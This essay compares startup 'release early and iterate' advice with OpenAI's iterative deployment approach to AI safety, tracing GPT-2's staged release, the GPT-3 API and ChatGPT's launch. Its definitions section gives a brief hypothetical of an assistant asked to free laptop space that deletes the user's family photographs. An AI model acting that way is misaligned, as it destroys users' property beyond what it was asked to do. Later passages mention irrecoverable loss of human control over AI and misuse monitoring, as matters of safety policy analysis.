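# Startup "ship early and iterate" culture and OpenAI's safety philosophy

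## What are "ship early and iterate" and iterative deployment?

"Ship early and iterate" is the startup practice of launching an unfinished product quickly, watching how people use it, and improving it in short cycles. Founders use it to find out what customers want. Iterative deployment is the term OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, uses for releasing successive AI systems in steps, so that the company and society learn from each before the next. OpenAI makes a larger claim for this practice, that releasing AI early and in steps makes later systems safer.

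The claim is striking because OpenAI also thinks its technology could do great damage. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption among the serious risks of what the company is trying to build. Makers of drugs and aircraft do most of their testing before the public uses the product. OpenAI also tests before release, but it holds that it can learn much of what it needs to know only after release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used to run an organisation that gives startups very similar advice about their products.

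### OpenAI and Y Combinator

That organisation is Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that invests in young companies in batches, coaches them, and then presents them to other investors. It has funded over 5,000 companies since 2005, according to its *Press & Media* page. Each company now gets $500,000 and three months of intensive work with the accelerator's partners. Y Combinator also helps companies prepare a public launch and find their first paying customers, often 40 or 50 of them from within its own network, according to its page *What Happens at YC*. Altman was a founder in the first batch in 2005. In February 2014, Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham announced him as its next president, explaining in *Sam Altman for President* that the accelerator needed to grow (Graham, 2014). Altman stepped down in May 2019 to concentrate on OpenAI, which he called more exciting and more complex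 than he had ever imagined (Altman, 2019).

He had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 with Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and a group that included Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. The founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), promised research free of any need for financial return and listed Y Combinator's research arm among donors who had committed a total of $1 billion. The laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first years (Fortune, 2015). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and since October 2025 the original nonprofit has controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a type of company legally required to pursue its stated mission. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its revenue between July and September 2026 was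 US$10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules engineers write for each task. Engineers build a structure with a great many adjustable numbers, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs improve. For example, a phone can find every picture of a dog in an album because its model learned the pattern from example photographs. As a result of this training process, the builders of a large model do not know in advance everything it can do.

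Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter to their landlord is using a deployed model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release, such as when OpenAI's engineers have a new model write the company's own software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The term usually covers the newest flagship model in a paid chatbot subscription, but not the small model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard.

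OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2025) sets a slightly lower bar, a system that does all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. For example, one system could prepare a family's tax return, teach the children chemistry and plan a factory's production, each at least as well as someone who does it for a living. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies.

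OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorts the ways AI can go wrong into human misuse, misalignment and societal disruption. Misuse is people applying AI in ways that break laws or violate democratic values, such as a swindler having a chatbot write a convincing email that appears to come from the victim's bank. Here the model does what its user asks, and OpenAI can close the user's account. Misalignment is an AI system acting against the instructions, goals or values of the people it is meant to serve, as when an assistant asked to free some space on a laptop deletes the family photographs. The user has done nothing wrong, so the fix has to be a change to the model or its permissions. Societal disruption covers effects that no single user or model causes, such as rising inequality or shifting social norms.

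### The two loops side by side

Both methods start from the idea that people inside a company cannot predict what people outside it will do with the product. Ralston (2017) argues in *YC's Essential Startup Advice* that founders should launch right away because there is no other way to fully understand customers' problems. Graham (2009) had made the point more strongly, writing that founders haven't really started work until they launch, because launching teaches them what they should have been building. OpenAI reasons about danger in much the same way. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse it encountered often differed from what it had feared most.

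| Step | Ship early and iterate | Iterative deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Launch at once, even with a mediocre product, if its usefulness outweighs its flaws | Test the model, then give access to it, to everyone or to a limited group |
| Observe | Talk to users and find out whether the product meets their needs | Collect feedback and monitor use for abuse and failures |
| Correct | Change the features, or the idea itself | Strengthen safeguards, change the model or the rules for its use; society adjusts as well |
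| Release again | Ship the improved version and repeat | Release the next system, usually a more capable one, and repeat |

OpenAI also describes its approach in language similar to startup advice. Ralston wrote that for great companies the cycle never ends. OpenAI's *Safety at every step*, a page for the general public, has the motto that safety doesn't stop, and describes a sequence of "Teach, Test, Share" in which feedback from real use helps make the AI safer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct".

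OpenAI's loop includes evaluating a model before release, a step with no equivalent in Ralston's essay. The company does this under its Preparedness Framework, which ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Where ordinary release would be wrong, OpenAI may restrict a model to trusted users, or release something the model has produced but not the model itself. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and that OpenAI must also make safe systems in the first place.

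The larger differences begin with what each company releases. A startup's second version is normally the same product with fewer faults. OpenAI's next model is usually more capable than the last, so it can fail in new ways, and fixing the old model does not guarantee anything about the new one. Iterative deployment therefore depends on AI improving in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. A founder who changes an online shop's checkout page does not need to assume this. OpenAI accepts that AI improves this way and describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, but it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

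Startups and OpenAI also learn about problems differently. Customers have good reason to complain to a startup when its product doesn't solve their problem, but a fraudster who finds a model useful will not report it to OpenAI. This is why OpenAI considers it important to keep its models on its own services. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* explains that offering access through those services, and through an API that lets outside developers connect their software to the model, allows the company to monitor for misuse and act on it. OpenAI can only catch problems this way if they leave a trace in its records.

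A bad launch by a startup mostly hurts people who knowingly took the risk: the founders, their investors, and some early customers, who can stop using the product. Y Combinator tells founders to look for 10 to 100 customers who love what they make, so a poor first version reaches few people. In December 2025, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that 800 million people used the company's products every week. A bad launch by OpenAI can also harm people who don't use its products, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam letter written by AI. Ralston's test for an early launch is whether the product's value to customers overwhelms its flaws. In that test, the same customers get the value and put up with the flaws, whereas OpenAI has to weigh benefits to some people against harm to others. This is a difference of degree, since a payments startup can lose strangers'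 money and OpenAI can begin with a few trusted testers.

The two methods differ most in how they correct mistakes. A startup can change its product, and if the change makes matters worse, it can perform a rollback, withdrawing the released version and restoring the earlier one. OpenAI can do the same with any model that runs on its own computers, but not with an open-we ‑model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published, because anyone may have copied and altered them. A rollback also cannot undo harm that has already happened.

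OpenAI also counts changes outside the company as correction, such as schools rewriting their examinations and banks warning customers about cloned voices. Altman writes that society must contend with each level of AI capability before the next, and that this "requires time". Y Combinator's advice has no such element. A founder wants the shortest possible cycle, because every extra week delays the next lesson. But a short cycle defeats the purpose if schools, courts and legislatures also need to catch up, because a company could follow the startup method perfectly and still leave them too little time to adapt.

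Simo, who joined OpenAI in 2025, contrasts it with ordinary product companies differently. She writes that the point at OpenAI is never just to ship something people love, and that the deeper question is whether a product helps the company learn and build toward safe AGI. She wrote this in a tribute for the company's tenth anniversary, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI sees itself than of how it makes launch decisions.

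### Two separate questions

The resemblance raises the question of whether the startup habit produced OpenAI's doctrine. Altman was president of Y Combinator and co-chair of OpenAI at the same time, and Altman (2016), in *YC Changes*, listed OpenAI among four groups that Y Combinator's research arm was supporting. This overlap shows only that the idea could have spread from one organisation to the other. In *Our principles*, Altman instead traces iterative deployment to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and says the episode led OpenAI to discover the strategy. That account is open to challenge. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its own safety history in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Answering the question requires dates, documents and testimony,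 as well as considering whether other causes would have led to the same doctrine anyway.

There is also the practical question of whether the method suits irrecoverable harm, which no later correction can undo. Such harm ranges from a single death to the permanent loss of human control over AI. OpenAI acknowledges the possibility, describing risks that run from damage to one person up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Releasing, observing and correcting works only if someone is still able to make the corrections, and if the early failures are small, visible and similar enough to the large ones that people can learn from them. Whether AI failures meet these conditions has to be judged from evidence about AI rather than from anyone's career experience.

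OpenAI's position on this is still changing. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. Such a rule would require some proof of safety before each new step, whereas the startup method requires almost no proof in advance.

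Knowing whether OpenAI took iterative deployment from startup culture would not tell us whether the method works. Philosophers call the mistake of judging an idea by its origin the genetic fallacy. Surgeons, for example, took the pre-operation checklist partly from aviation, but finding out whether checklists save patients requires studying operations, not the history of the borrowing. Similarly, OpenAI may have taken its doctrine directly from Y Combinator and still be right that AI is best made safe through use, or it may have developed the doctrine independently, after long thought about GPT-2, and be wrong. Nor would it follow that the method came from startups if it turned out to suit AI badly.

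The method's origins have a modest use as a warning. If OpenAI's leaders carried it over from a setting where mistakes had minor consequences, their confidence in it rests partly on successes that are weak evidence about AI. An outsider should then give that confidence less weight and check more carefully whether the conditions that made the method work for startups still hold.

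## How does the startup method work, and what does it depend on?

Early release began as advice about finding bugs, years before Y Combinator existed. In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote over the internet, worked so well. Like most developers, he had believed that a large program should be released rarely, after a few experts had spent months removing bugs, because early versions are buggy and users lose patience. But around 1991 Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released a new version of the system's core more than once a day.

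Raymond argued that each new user runs a program slightly differently, so more users run into more of its faults. He thought that with thousands of them looking, almost any fault would be obvious to somebody. He summarized this as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and drew from it the rule "Release early. Release often. And listen to your customers." Torvalds told him that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

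Linux had advantages that most products lack. Its users could read and change the code, and some cared enough to send in corrections unasked. Torvalds also numbered his versions so that cautious users could stay with a stable one. Still, of the texts behind startup practice, Raymond's comes closest to OpenAI's safety claim, because he valued release as a way to find faults, while later writers cared more about whether anyone wanted the product.

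### From finding bugs to finding customers

In *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn*, Graham (2006) wrote that the advice he repeated most was to release early. He meant releasing a version with few features, not a buggy one, because users hate bugs but will accept a small product that keeps gaining features. He also argued that launching exposes a bad idea, or founders who can't stand each other, while there is still time to act. Founders work harder after a launch, he wrote, because problems that were merely interesting become alarming once customers can see them. In 2009 Graham shortened the advice to "Launch fast and iterate". He argued that startups most often fail by running out of cash before they have made something people want, so a company that spends little gets more attempts.

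His evidence was that he had seen many startups die from releasing too slowly and none from releasing too quickly. Y Combinator was about a year old at the time, so his impression came from a small number of companies. He conceded in a note that a startup can die from releasing something full of bugs and fixing them too slowly.

Altman (2015) collected the accelerator's advice in *Startup Playbook* while he was its president. He called the cycle of watching users and improving the product a "product improvement engine" and told founders to let it drive everything else in the company. He added that a product that gets 5% better every week will really compound. Taken literally, the product would be about 12.6 times as good after a year (1.05^52), compared with about 1.8 times if it improved 5% every month. Nobody can measure quality this exactly, but the difference shows why startup writers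 care so much about the length of the cycle.

Eric Ries, an entrepreneur, turned the habit into a management method called the lean startup, based on a cycle he named build-measure-learn. Founders build a minimum viable product, measure what customers do with it, and learn whether to carry on or change course. Wikipedia's *Lean startup*, following Ries, defines a minimum viable product as the version that lets a team learn the most about customers for the least effort. It can be as little as a web page that describes a service and counts how many visitors try to buy it. Lecture slides from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2012) give the aim as "Minimize TOTAL time through the loop". The total includes waiting, so a team that writes its code in a day and then waits a month for sales figures still has a cycle of a month.

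The best-known line about shipping early comes from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who told internet entrepreneurs that if they weren't "somewhat embarrassed" by their first launch, they had released too late (Abkowitz, 2009, *How LinkedIn's founder got started*). He had learned this from the failure of his first company, SocialNet, where he expected to spend months in secret and then release the perfect product, as he recalled in Business Insider's *LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman shares 3 lessons he learned from the failure*. By 2017, in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Imperfect is perfect*, he had dropped the word "somewhat", but he explained that he had never meant to encourage recklessness. If a launch brings lawsuits or drives users away, he said, the company launched too soon.

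Facebook turned the boldest version of the advice into a slogan, "Move fast and break things". In his February 2012 letter to investors, excerpted by NBC Bay Area, Mark Zuckerberg quoted the slogan and explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". He worried that growing companies come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, later complained in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* that people often misunderstood the slogan. To him it meant leaving a comfortable position to reach a better one, as Facebook did when it opened its student network to everyone and risked losing the students.

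On 30 April 2014 Zuckerberg announced a replacement, "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). He promised outside developers that Facebook would keep its core interfaces stable for two years and fix major bugs within 48 hours, The Next Web (2014) reported. Developers had often complained that Facebook's updates broke their apps, but the reason he gave for the change was speed. AP quoted him as saying that fixing the bugs "was slowing us down". The critic Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, accepted this reason and described the change as a renewed commitment to efficiency. That is slightly unfair to him, because in the same speech he also admitted that Facebook's hacker culture was "focused on us" and not on the people it served, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*. Even so, the harm he described was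 mainly to Facebook.

### One product, two cycles

More planning doesn't stop founders from guessing wrong about customers, partly because they often don't know who their customers are. In 2006 the discussion site Reddit had almost half a million visitors a month, and according to Graham its founders had no idea who those people were. Forecasts don't help much either. According to the entrepreneur Derek Sivers's notes on Ries's book, Ries argues that forecasts are accurate only when they are based on a long, stable history, which a startup doesn't have.

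Asking people what they want is better than guessing, but people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. On Masters of Scale, Hoffman gives the example of photo tagging. If you ask people whether they'd like a website where others can post pictures of them, label them by name and show them to their friends first, most will say no. Yet Facebook's users took to it. Hoffman was an early investor in Facebook and may exaggerate how happy everyone was, but what people did still differed from what they said. For the same reason, Altman tells founders to sit in customers' offices and watch them use the product, and to consider what people do as well as what they say.

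Suppose two friends want to sell appointment software to hairdressers. They believe salons lose business because customers can't book at night, and they plan to spend a year building calendars, payments and staff rotas. Instead they spend two weeks on a web page that lists free times. When someone books, one of them phones the salon with the appointment. Six salons agree to try it.

Within a fortnight the founders know things they could not have learned from their plan. Customers do book at night, so the guess was partly right. But the salon owners hardly mention this and complain instead that people who book online often don't turn up. The founders had asked them about bookings but never about missed appointments. So the founders drop the staff rotas, which nobody has requested, and release a second version in which each customer pays a £10 deposit and gets a text message the day before.

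Missed appointments now fall, but so do bookings, and a few regulars ring their salon to object to paying in advance. Because the founders changed two things at once, they can't tell how much each one helped. So they run an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares the results. Half the customers see the deposit and half don't, while everyone gets the text message. The message alone prevents most of the missed appointments, so the founders roll back the deposit and keep the message. They have lost perhaps ten days' work. If they had followed the original plan, they would have met the same problem a year later, with most of their money gone.

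Wufoo, a startup whose product let people design online forms, released the form designer before it had built the database underneath. Graham reports that 83,000 people came to try it. Linux users complained that it relied too much on Flash, an add-on for web browsers, so the company rewrote the software to avoid it. If Wufoo had waited to release everything at once, it would have built Flash more deeply into the product before anyone objected.

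Large companies run many such cycles at once. Zuckerberg told Masters of Scale that probably 10,000 versions of Facebook were running at any moment. Without having to persuade several layers of management first, an engineer could test an idea on 10,000 or 50,000 people and see how it affected sharing, friendships and revenue. If the idea worked, it became part of the baseline that other engineers had to improve on. If it failed, Facebook added it to a record of lessons.

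### When the method pays

The two founders could risk being wrong because failure did little damage, feedback was quick and honest, and they could withdraw a version that didn't work. Startups that raise outside money usually have a further advantage, because their investors hold many companies and can absorb the failure of any one. The method works to the extent that these four conditions hold.

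Shipping early depends on failure being cheap. Caution used to make more commercial sense. In *If There Aren't Any Typos In This Essay, We Launched Too Late!*, Hoffman (2017) recalls products from early in his career that needed raw materials and distribution that was slow and expensive to arrange. A company selling such products might get only one chance. Software removed much of the cost of a second attempt.

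Physical products can still follow the method, but with more at stake. Kara Goldin, founder of the drinks company Hint, wanted to know whether people liked the taste of her preservative-free, fruit-flavoured water, so she started selling it while she was still looking for a way to make it last longer than a few weeks. She told Masters of Scale that she constantly checked the bottles for mould. She learned what she needed to, but a mistake could have made a customer ill, which is a different sort of failure from an ugly website. Hoffman commented that every entrepreneur must walk the line "between fixable and fatal".

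Altman made some allowance for this in the *Playbook*. He wrote that most biotechnology and "hard tech" companies should begin by talking to potential customers and then build the smallest useful part of the technology. He still expected them to move fast, and pointed out that companies building rockets and nuclear reactors manage to do so. OpenAI took four and a half years to launch a product, and Altman later said it "went against all of the YC advice", according to Fortune (2023).

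The startup method depends on quick and honest feedback. Customers keep booking through the salon software only if they like it. They have no reason to hide their opinion, and the founders see the result within days. Founders can still misjudge their progress by tracking the wrong number. Altman warns against counting sign-ups while ignoring how many people stay, and Graham observed that measuring something has an uncanny tendency to improve it, so founders should be careful what they measure.

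Startups are told to measure mostly growth. *Startup = Growth* (Graham, 2012) defines a startup as a company designed to grow fast and suggests using growth to guide almost every decision. Growth is a good measure of whether customers want something, but it can easily miss harm that is slow or falls on people who aren't customers. If a salon's receptionist loses her job because of the booking software, the founders' figures include the salon as a satisfied customer but leave out the lost job.

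**The method depends on being able to withdraw a version.** When Zuckerberg defended learning as fast as possible, he was talking about internet software "that you can change every day". The founders in the example could remove the deposit in an afternoon and refund the few people who had paid it. Mistakes with personal information are harder to put right, because an engineer can restore an old privacy setting in minutes but can't make strangers forget what they have already read. In November 2011, three months before the "break things" letter became public, Facebook agreed to a 20-year settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the agreement resolved an investigation into various practices and required changes to how the company treated user data and privacy settings.

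**Investors with many companies.** According to Graham, half the companies in a typical venture fund fail, most of the others give mediocre returns, and one or two succeed so spectacularly that they "make the fund". One speaker in *A Conversation with Paul Graham* (2018) estimated that maybe five of the about 150 startups in a Y Combinator batch would become giant.

An investor with many startups can sensibly tell every founder to hurry, even though the advice will cause some companies to fail that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Ten return nothing, nine return $1 million each, and one returns $50 million, so the fund gets back $59 million. If all 20 founders take bigger risks, perhaps 14 companies return nothing, four return $1 million each, and two return $50 million each. Four more companies have failed, but the fund gets back $104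 million.

The bet looks worse for each founder, who has only one company. Altman replies that starting a company isn't very risky for a good technologist's career, because there will be other jobs. The fund's arithmetic also depends on the fund losing no more than the $1 million it put into each company, and on one company's collapse not causing the other 19 to fail. If a single failure could bring down the whole fund, a few large successes would no longer make up for taking more risks.

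### What studies have measured

Most startup writers argue from companies they know, and they know far more about successful companies than failed ones. In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) instead studied a large sample of high-technology startups. They tracked which companies used A/B testing tools and when they began using them, and compared performance with and without the tools. Relatively few companies used them, despite the attention in the business press. In the later journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, companies that used the tools improved their performance by 30% to 100% after a year of use.

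Performance here mostly means website traffic. Companies that tested also introduced more new product features. Younger companies that tested failed faster, while older ones that tested were more likely to grow large. Koning and colleagues also found that companies with experienced managers gained more from testing. The faster failures fit the startup writers' theory, since a founder who learns in six months that nobody wants the product has saved years. But companies choose when to start testing, and some probably start just as they hire better managers or raise money, either of which could also bring in more visitors. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

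A randomised trial avoids this problem. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo et al., 2020) reports one with 116 Italian startups. Every startup received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught a randomly chosen group to work like scientists, by setting out a theory of why their idea should succeed and rigorously testing its predictions. The other founders used their own intuition to assess ideas. Over about a year, with 16 rounds of data, the founders taught the scientific approach performed better. They were more likely to switch to a different idea, and no more likely to give up.

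This trial is good evidence for experimenting carefully, but only indirect evidence for launching early. Both groups learned to seek feedback from the market, so the trial compared two ways of using that feedback rather than comparing founders who went to customers with founders who only planned. A founder who launches quickly with no clear idea of what would prove her wrong resembles the comparison group, which did worse.

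Neither study measured harm to outsiders. A gambling site that used A/B tests to keep addicts playing longer would have counted as a success by the usual measures of startup performance. The results support the claim that careful experiments help startups find products that people want, but they don't show whether the products became safer or who was harmed by the failed ones.

### One-way and two-way doors

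Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued in his letter to shareholders for 2015 that the speed of a decision should depend on whether it can be reversed. He called irreversible decisions one-way doors and said they should be made slowly, with wide consultation. Most decisions, he wrote, are two-way doors, which a capable person or a small group can make quickly because they can reverse a bad choice. In the hairdressing example, charging a deposit is a two-way door because the founders can stop charging it, but selling customers' phone numbers to an advertiser is a one-way door because they can't take the numbers back.

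Bezos worried mostly about excessive caution. He thought that as companies grow, they start to apply the slow procedure to everything and stop inventing. He mentioned the opposite mistake only in a footnote, saying that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors die before they get large. He acknowledged that this creates survivorship bias. People who study successful companies will find many that were too slow and few that were too hasty. The same bias may have affected Graham's impression that startups never die from releasing too quickly.

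Zuckerberg used a similar rule to decide whether Facebook's engineers could try something. He asked himself, "is this going to destroy the company?", and if the answer was no and the experiment wasn't too expensive, he generally let them go ahead. His question leaves out harm to anyone else. Facebook could easily survive an experiment that did lasting damage to some of its users. Bezos's distinction is more useful here because it can cover anyone's loss.

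However, it requires people to know whether a decision can be reversed before they make it. Sometimes this is obvious, as with the phone numbers. But the argument for releasing early is that founders are bad at predicting what will happen when other people use their product. If they can't predict how customers will behave, they may also be wrong about which mistakes they can undo.

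## How did OpenAI come to treat release as a safety measure?

OpenAI's first plan for keeping AI safe involved releasing less of its work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It feared that companies close to building AGI would race each other and skip precautions. If another safety-conscious project got close first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter does not mention learning from users, but OpenAI did believe that it had to work at the cutting edge to have enough influence over AI's effects, and that AI would have a broad impact on society before anyone built AGI.

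### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing.

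OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

In its February announcement, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months; it did not promise a series of releases. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version, and MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had revised its earlier stance. From then on, OpenAI released larger versions in turn, leaving time after each to look for harm, and shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers in the meantime.

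| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | OpenAI's reasoning or findings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Feared misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Thought misuse much less likely than with the full model, and similar models within many groups' reach |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far |

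(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

OpenAI drew on outside research in its release decisions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it generally more cautious. By November, the Cornell researchers had scored the credibility of three model sizes out of 10: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, which had scored 0.65 points higher than the smallest of the three. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

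Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them written by a machine. A detector that classified 95% of both human and machine posts correctly would catch 95 of the machine posts but wrongly flag 495 human posts.

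OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. GPT-2 had open weights, so the lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it would be for a model OpenAI ran itself. Staging also became less of a barrier as the year went on. By August, Nvidia's researchers had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, and by November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still completed its remaining stage, to give other developers a complete test case. It wrote in its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that staging was valuable because it allowed time between releases to analyse risks and benefits.

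### GPT-3 and the move to a paid service

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, in a private beta open only to approved users, rather than publishing the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI argued that broadening access gradually was "inherently safer" than publishing a model it could not take back, because it could not predict how people would use its models.

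Developers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. It considered applications especially easy to abuse if they let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject. OpenAI could limit the length of the output or require a person to check it, and could cut off developers whose applications caused harm.

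With the API, unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI could watch how people used the model and correct mistakes after release. OpenAI (2024) later gave an example in a comment to a US government agency on open-weight models, describing how it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines and neither company could have stopped them. The API release also brought in both safety lessons and revenue, which GPT-2's release had not done.

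In March 2022, after almost two years of experience with the API, OpenAI described its approach to release in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. It analysed risks before release, started with a small number of users, and tested new kinds of use with a few customers. It also monitored usage, limited how much each customer could generate, and reviewed launches and safety incidents afterwards. It aimed to learn as much as possible at a small scale before allowing wider use. OpenAI had recently ended the API's waiting list because it had become more confident that it could detect misuse.

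OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly try to sway public opinion. But it reported stopping hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some wanted to generate spam promoting dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies.

The post's best example of learning concerns the length of texts. OpenAI had expected propagandists to want long misleading articles, like those they had written by hand in the past, so it capped how much text the model could produce at once. A pilot study of longer texts then found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger. OpenAI would have found this hard to learn without real users, but it needed only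 a pilot rather than a release to everyone.

The larger claim, that misuse often differed from what OpenAI had feared most, is harder to judge because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. Someone advertising fake pills has to send a lot of spam, which makes them easier to detect than a competent intelligence service trying to look like an ordinary customer. Influence operations may have been rare on GPT-3, or they may have been harder to spot. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but the post has too few figures to settle the question.

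OpenAI also found that safety research could improve its products. It had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' intentions more closely, as part of its long-term alignment research, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. This made it easier to believe that serving customers and making AI safe went together, though the post warned that they would sometimes conflict. More powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, which would delay profits, and automated copywriting could suit its users while filling the internet with poor text.

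### ChatGPT, the preview that became a mass product

In November 2022, OpenAI called ChatGPT "the latest step" in its iterative deployment of safer and more useful systems. OpenAI said in the launch post that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model that writes computer code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions and asked users for feedback. On launch day, VentureBeat described the release as an early demo.

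In September 2026, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave a more practical account of ChatGPT's launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, and its staff could see only flaws in the older GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT. Brockman saw the launch as a way to get the infrastructure for serving a language model working before GPT-4 needed it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after what he called a six-month delay.

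OpenAI's "low-key research preview" then attracted so many people that, according to Brockman, every system that could break did. The login page was one of the main bottlenecks. Brockman had not foreseen that people would love GPT-3.5, which he called his own "prediction error".

Brockman's account is consistent with the launch post, since a company can want both to get feedback on harmful answers and to test its servers. Releasing the weaker model while holding back the stronger one also fits iterative deployment well. But any internet company tests its servers, and doing so would have been a good reason to launch even if OpenAI had learned nothing about safety. Brockman was also recalling his own thinking almost four years later, so his account is weaker evidence of why his colleagues supported the launch.

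Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that the company had not told the board about ChatGPT before launching it. This is easier to understand if management expected a minor research demo. But it means that the directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, did not know in advance about the most consequential release in its history, because the company had misjudged how much it would matter.

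This misjudgement supports OpenAI's view that people inside a company can't predict what the public will do with a model. But it also counts against iterative deployment. Releases are supposed to reach society in manageable steps, and OpenAI could not tell how large this step would be. GPT-3.5 was a modest improvement on models that developers could already use, yet it changed how schools, offices and investors thought about AI.

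In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that massively increased spending on language models and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. These effects don't depend on what OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's users. If the launch made rival companies hurry, it created the kind of safety risk OpenAI had worried about in its Charter, and monitoring ChatGPT's conversations would not have reduced that risk.

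### The 2023 promise to change course

OpenAI gave its fullest argument for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. It wanted to avoid situations where humanity has only "one shot to get it right". By deploying weaker systems first, it hoped to make mistakes while the stakes were still relatively low, and to give people and governments time to adapt the economy and pass regulation. It recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also valued access for its own sake, because it thought more use of AI would generally do good.

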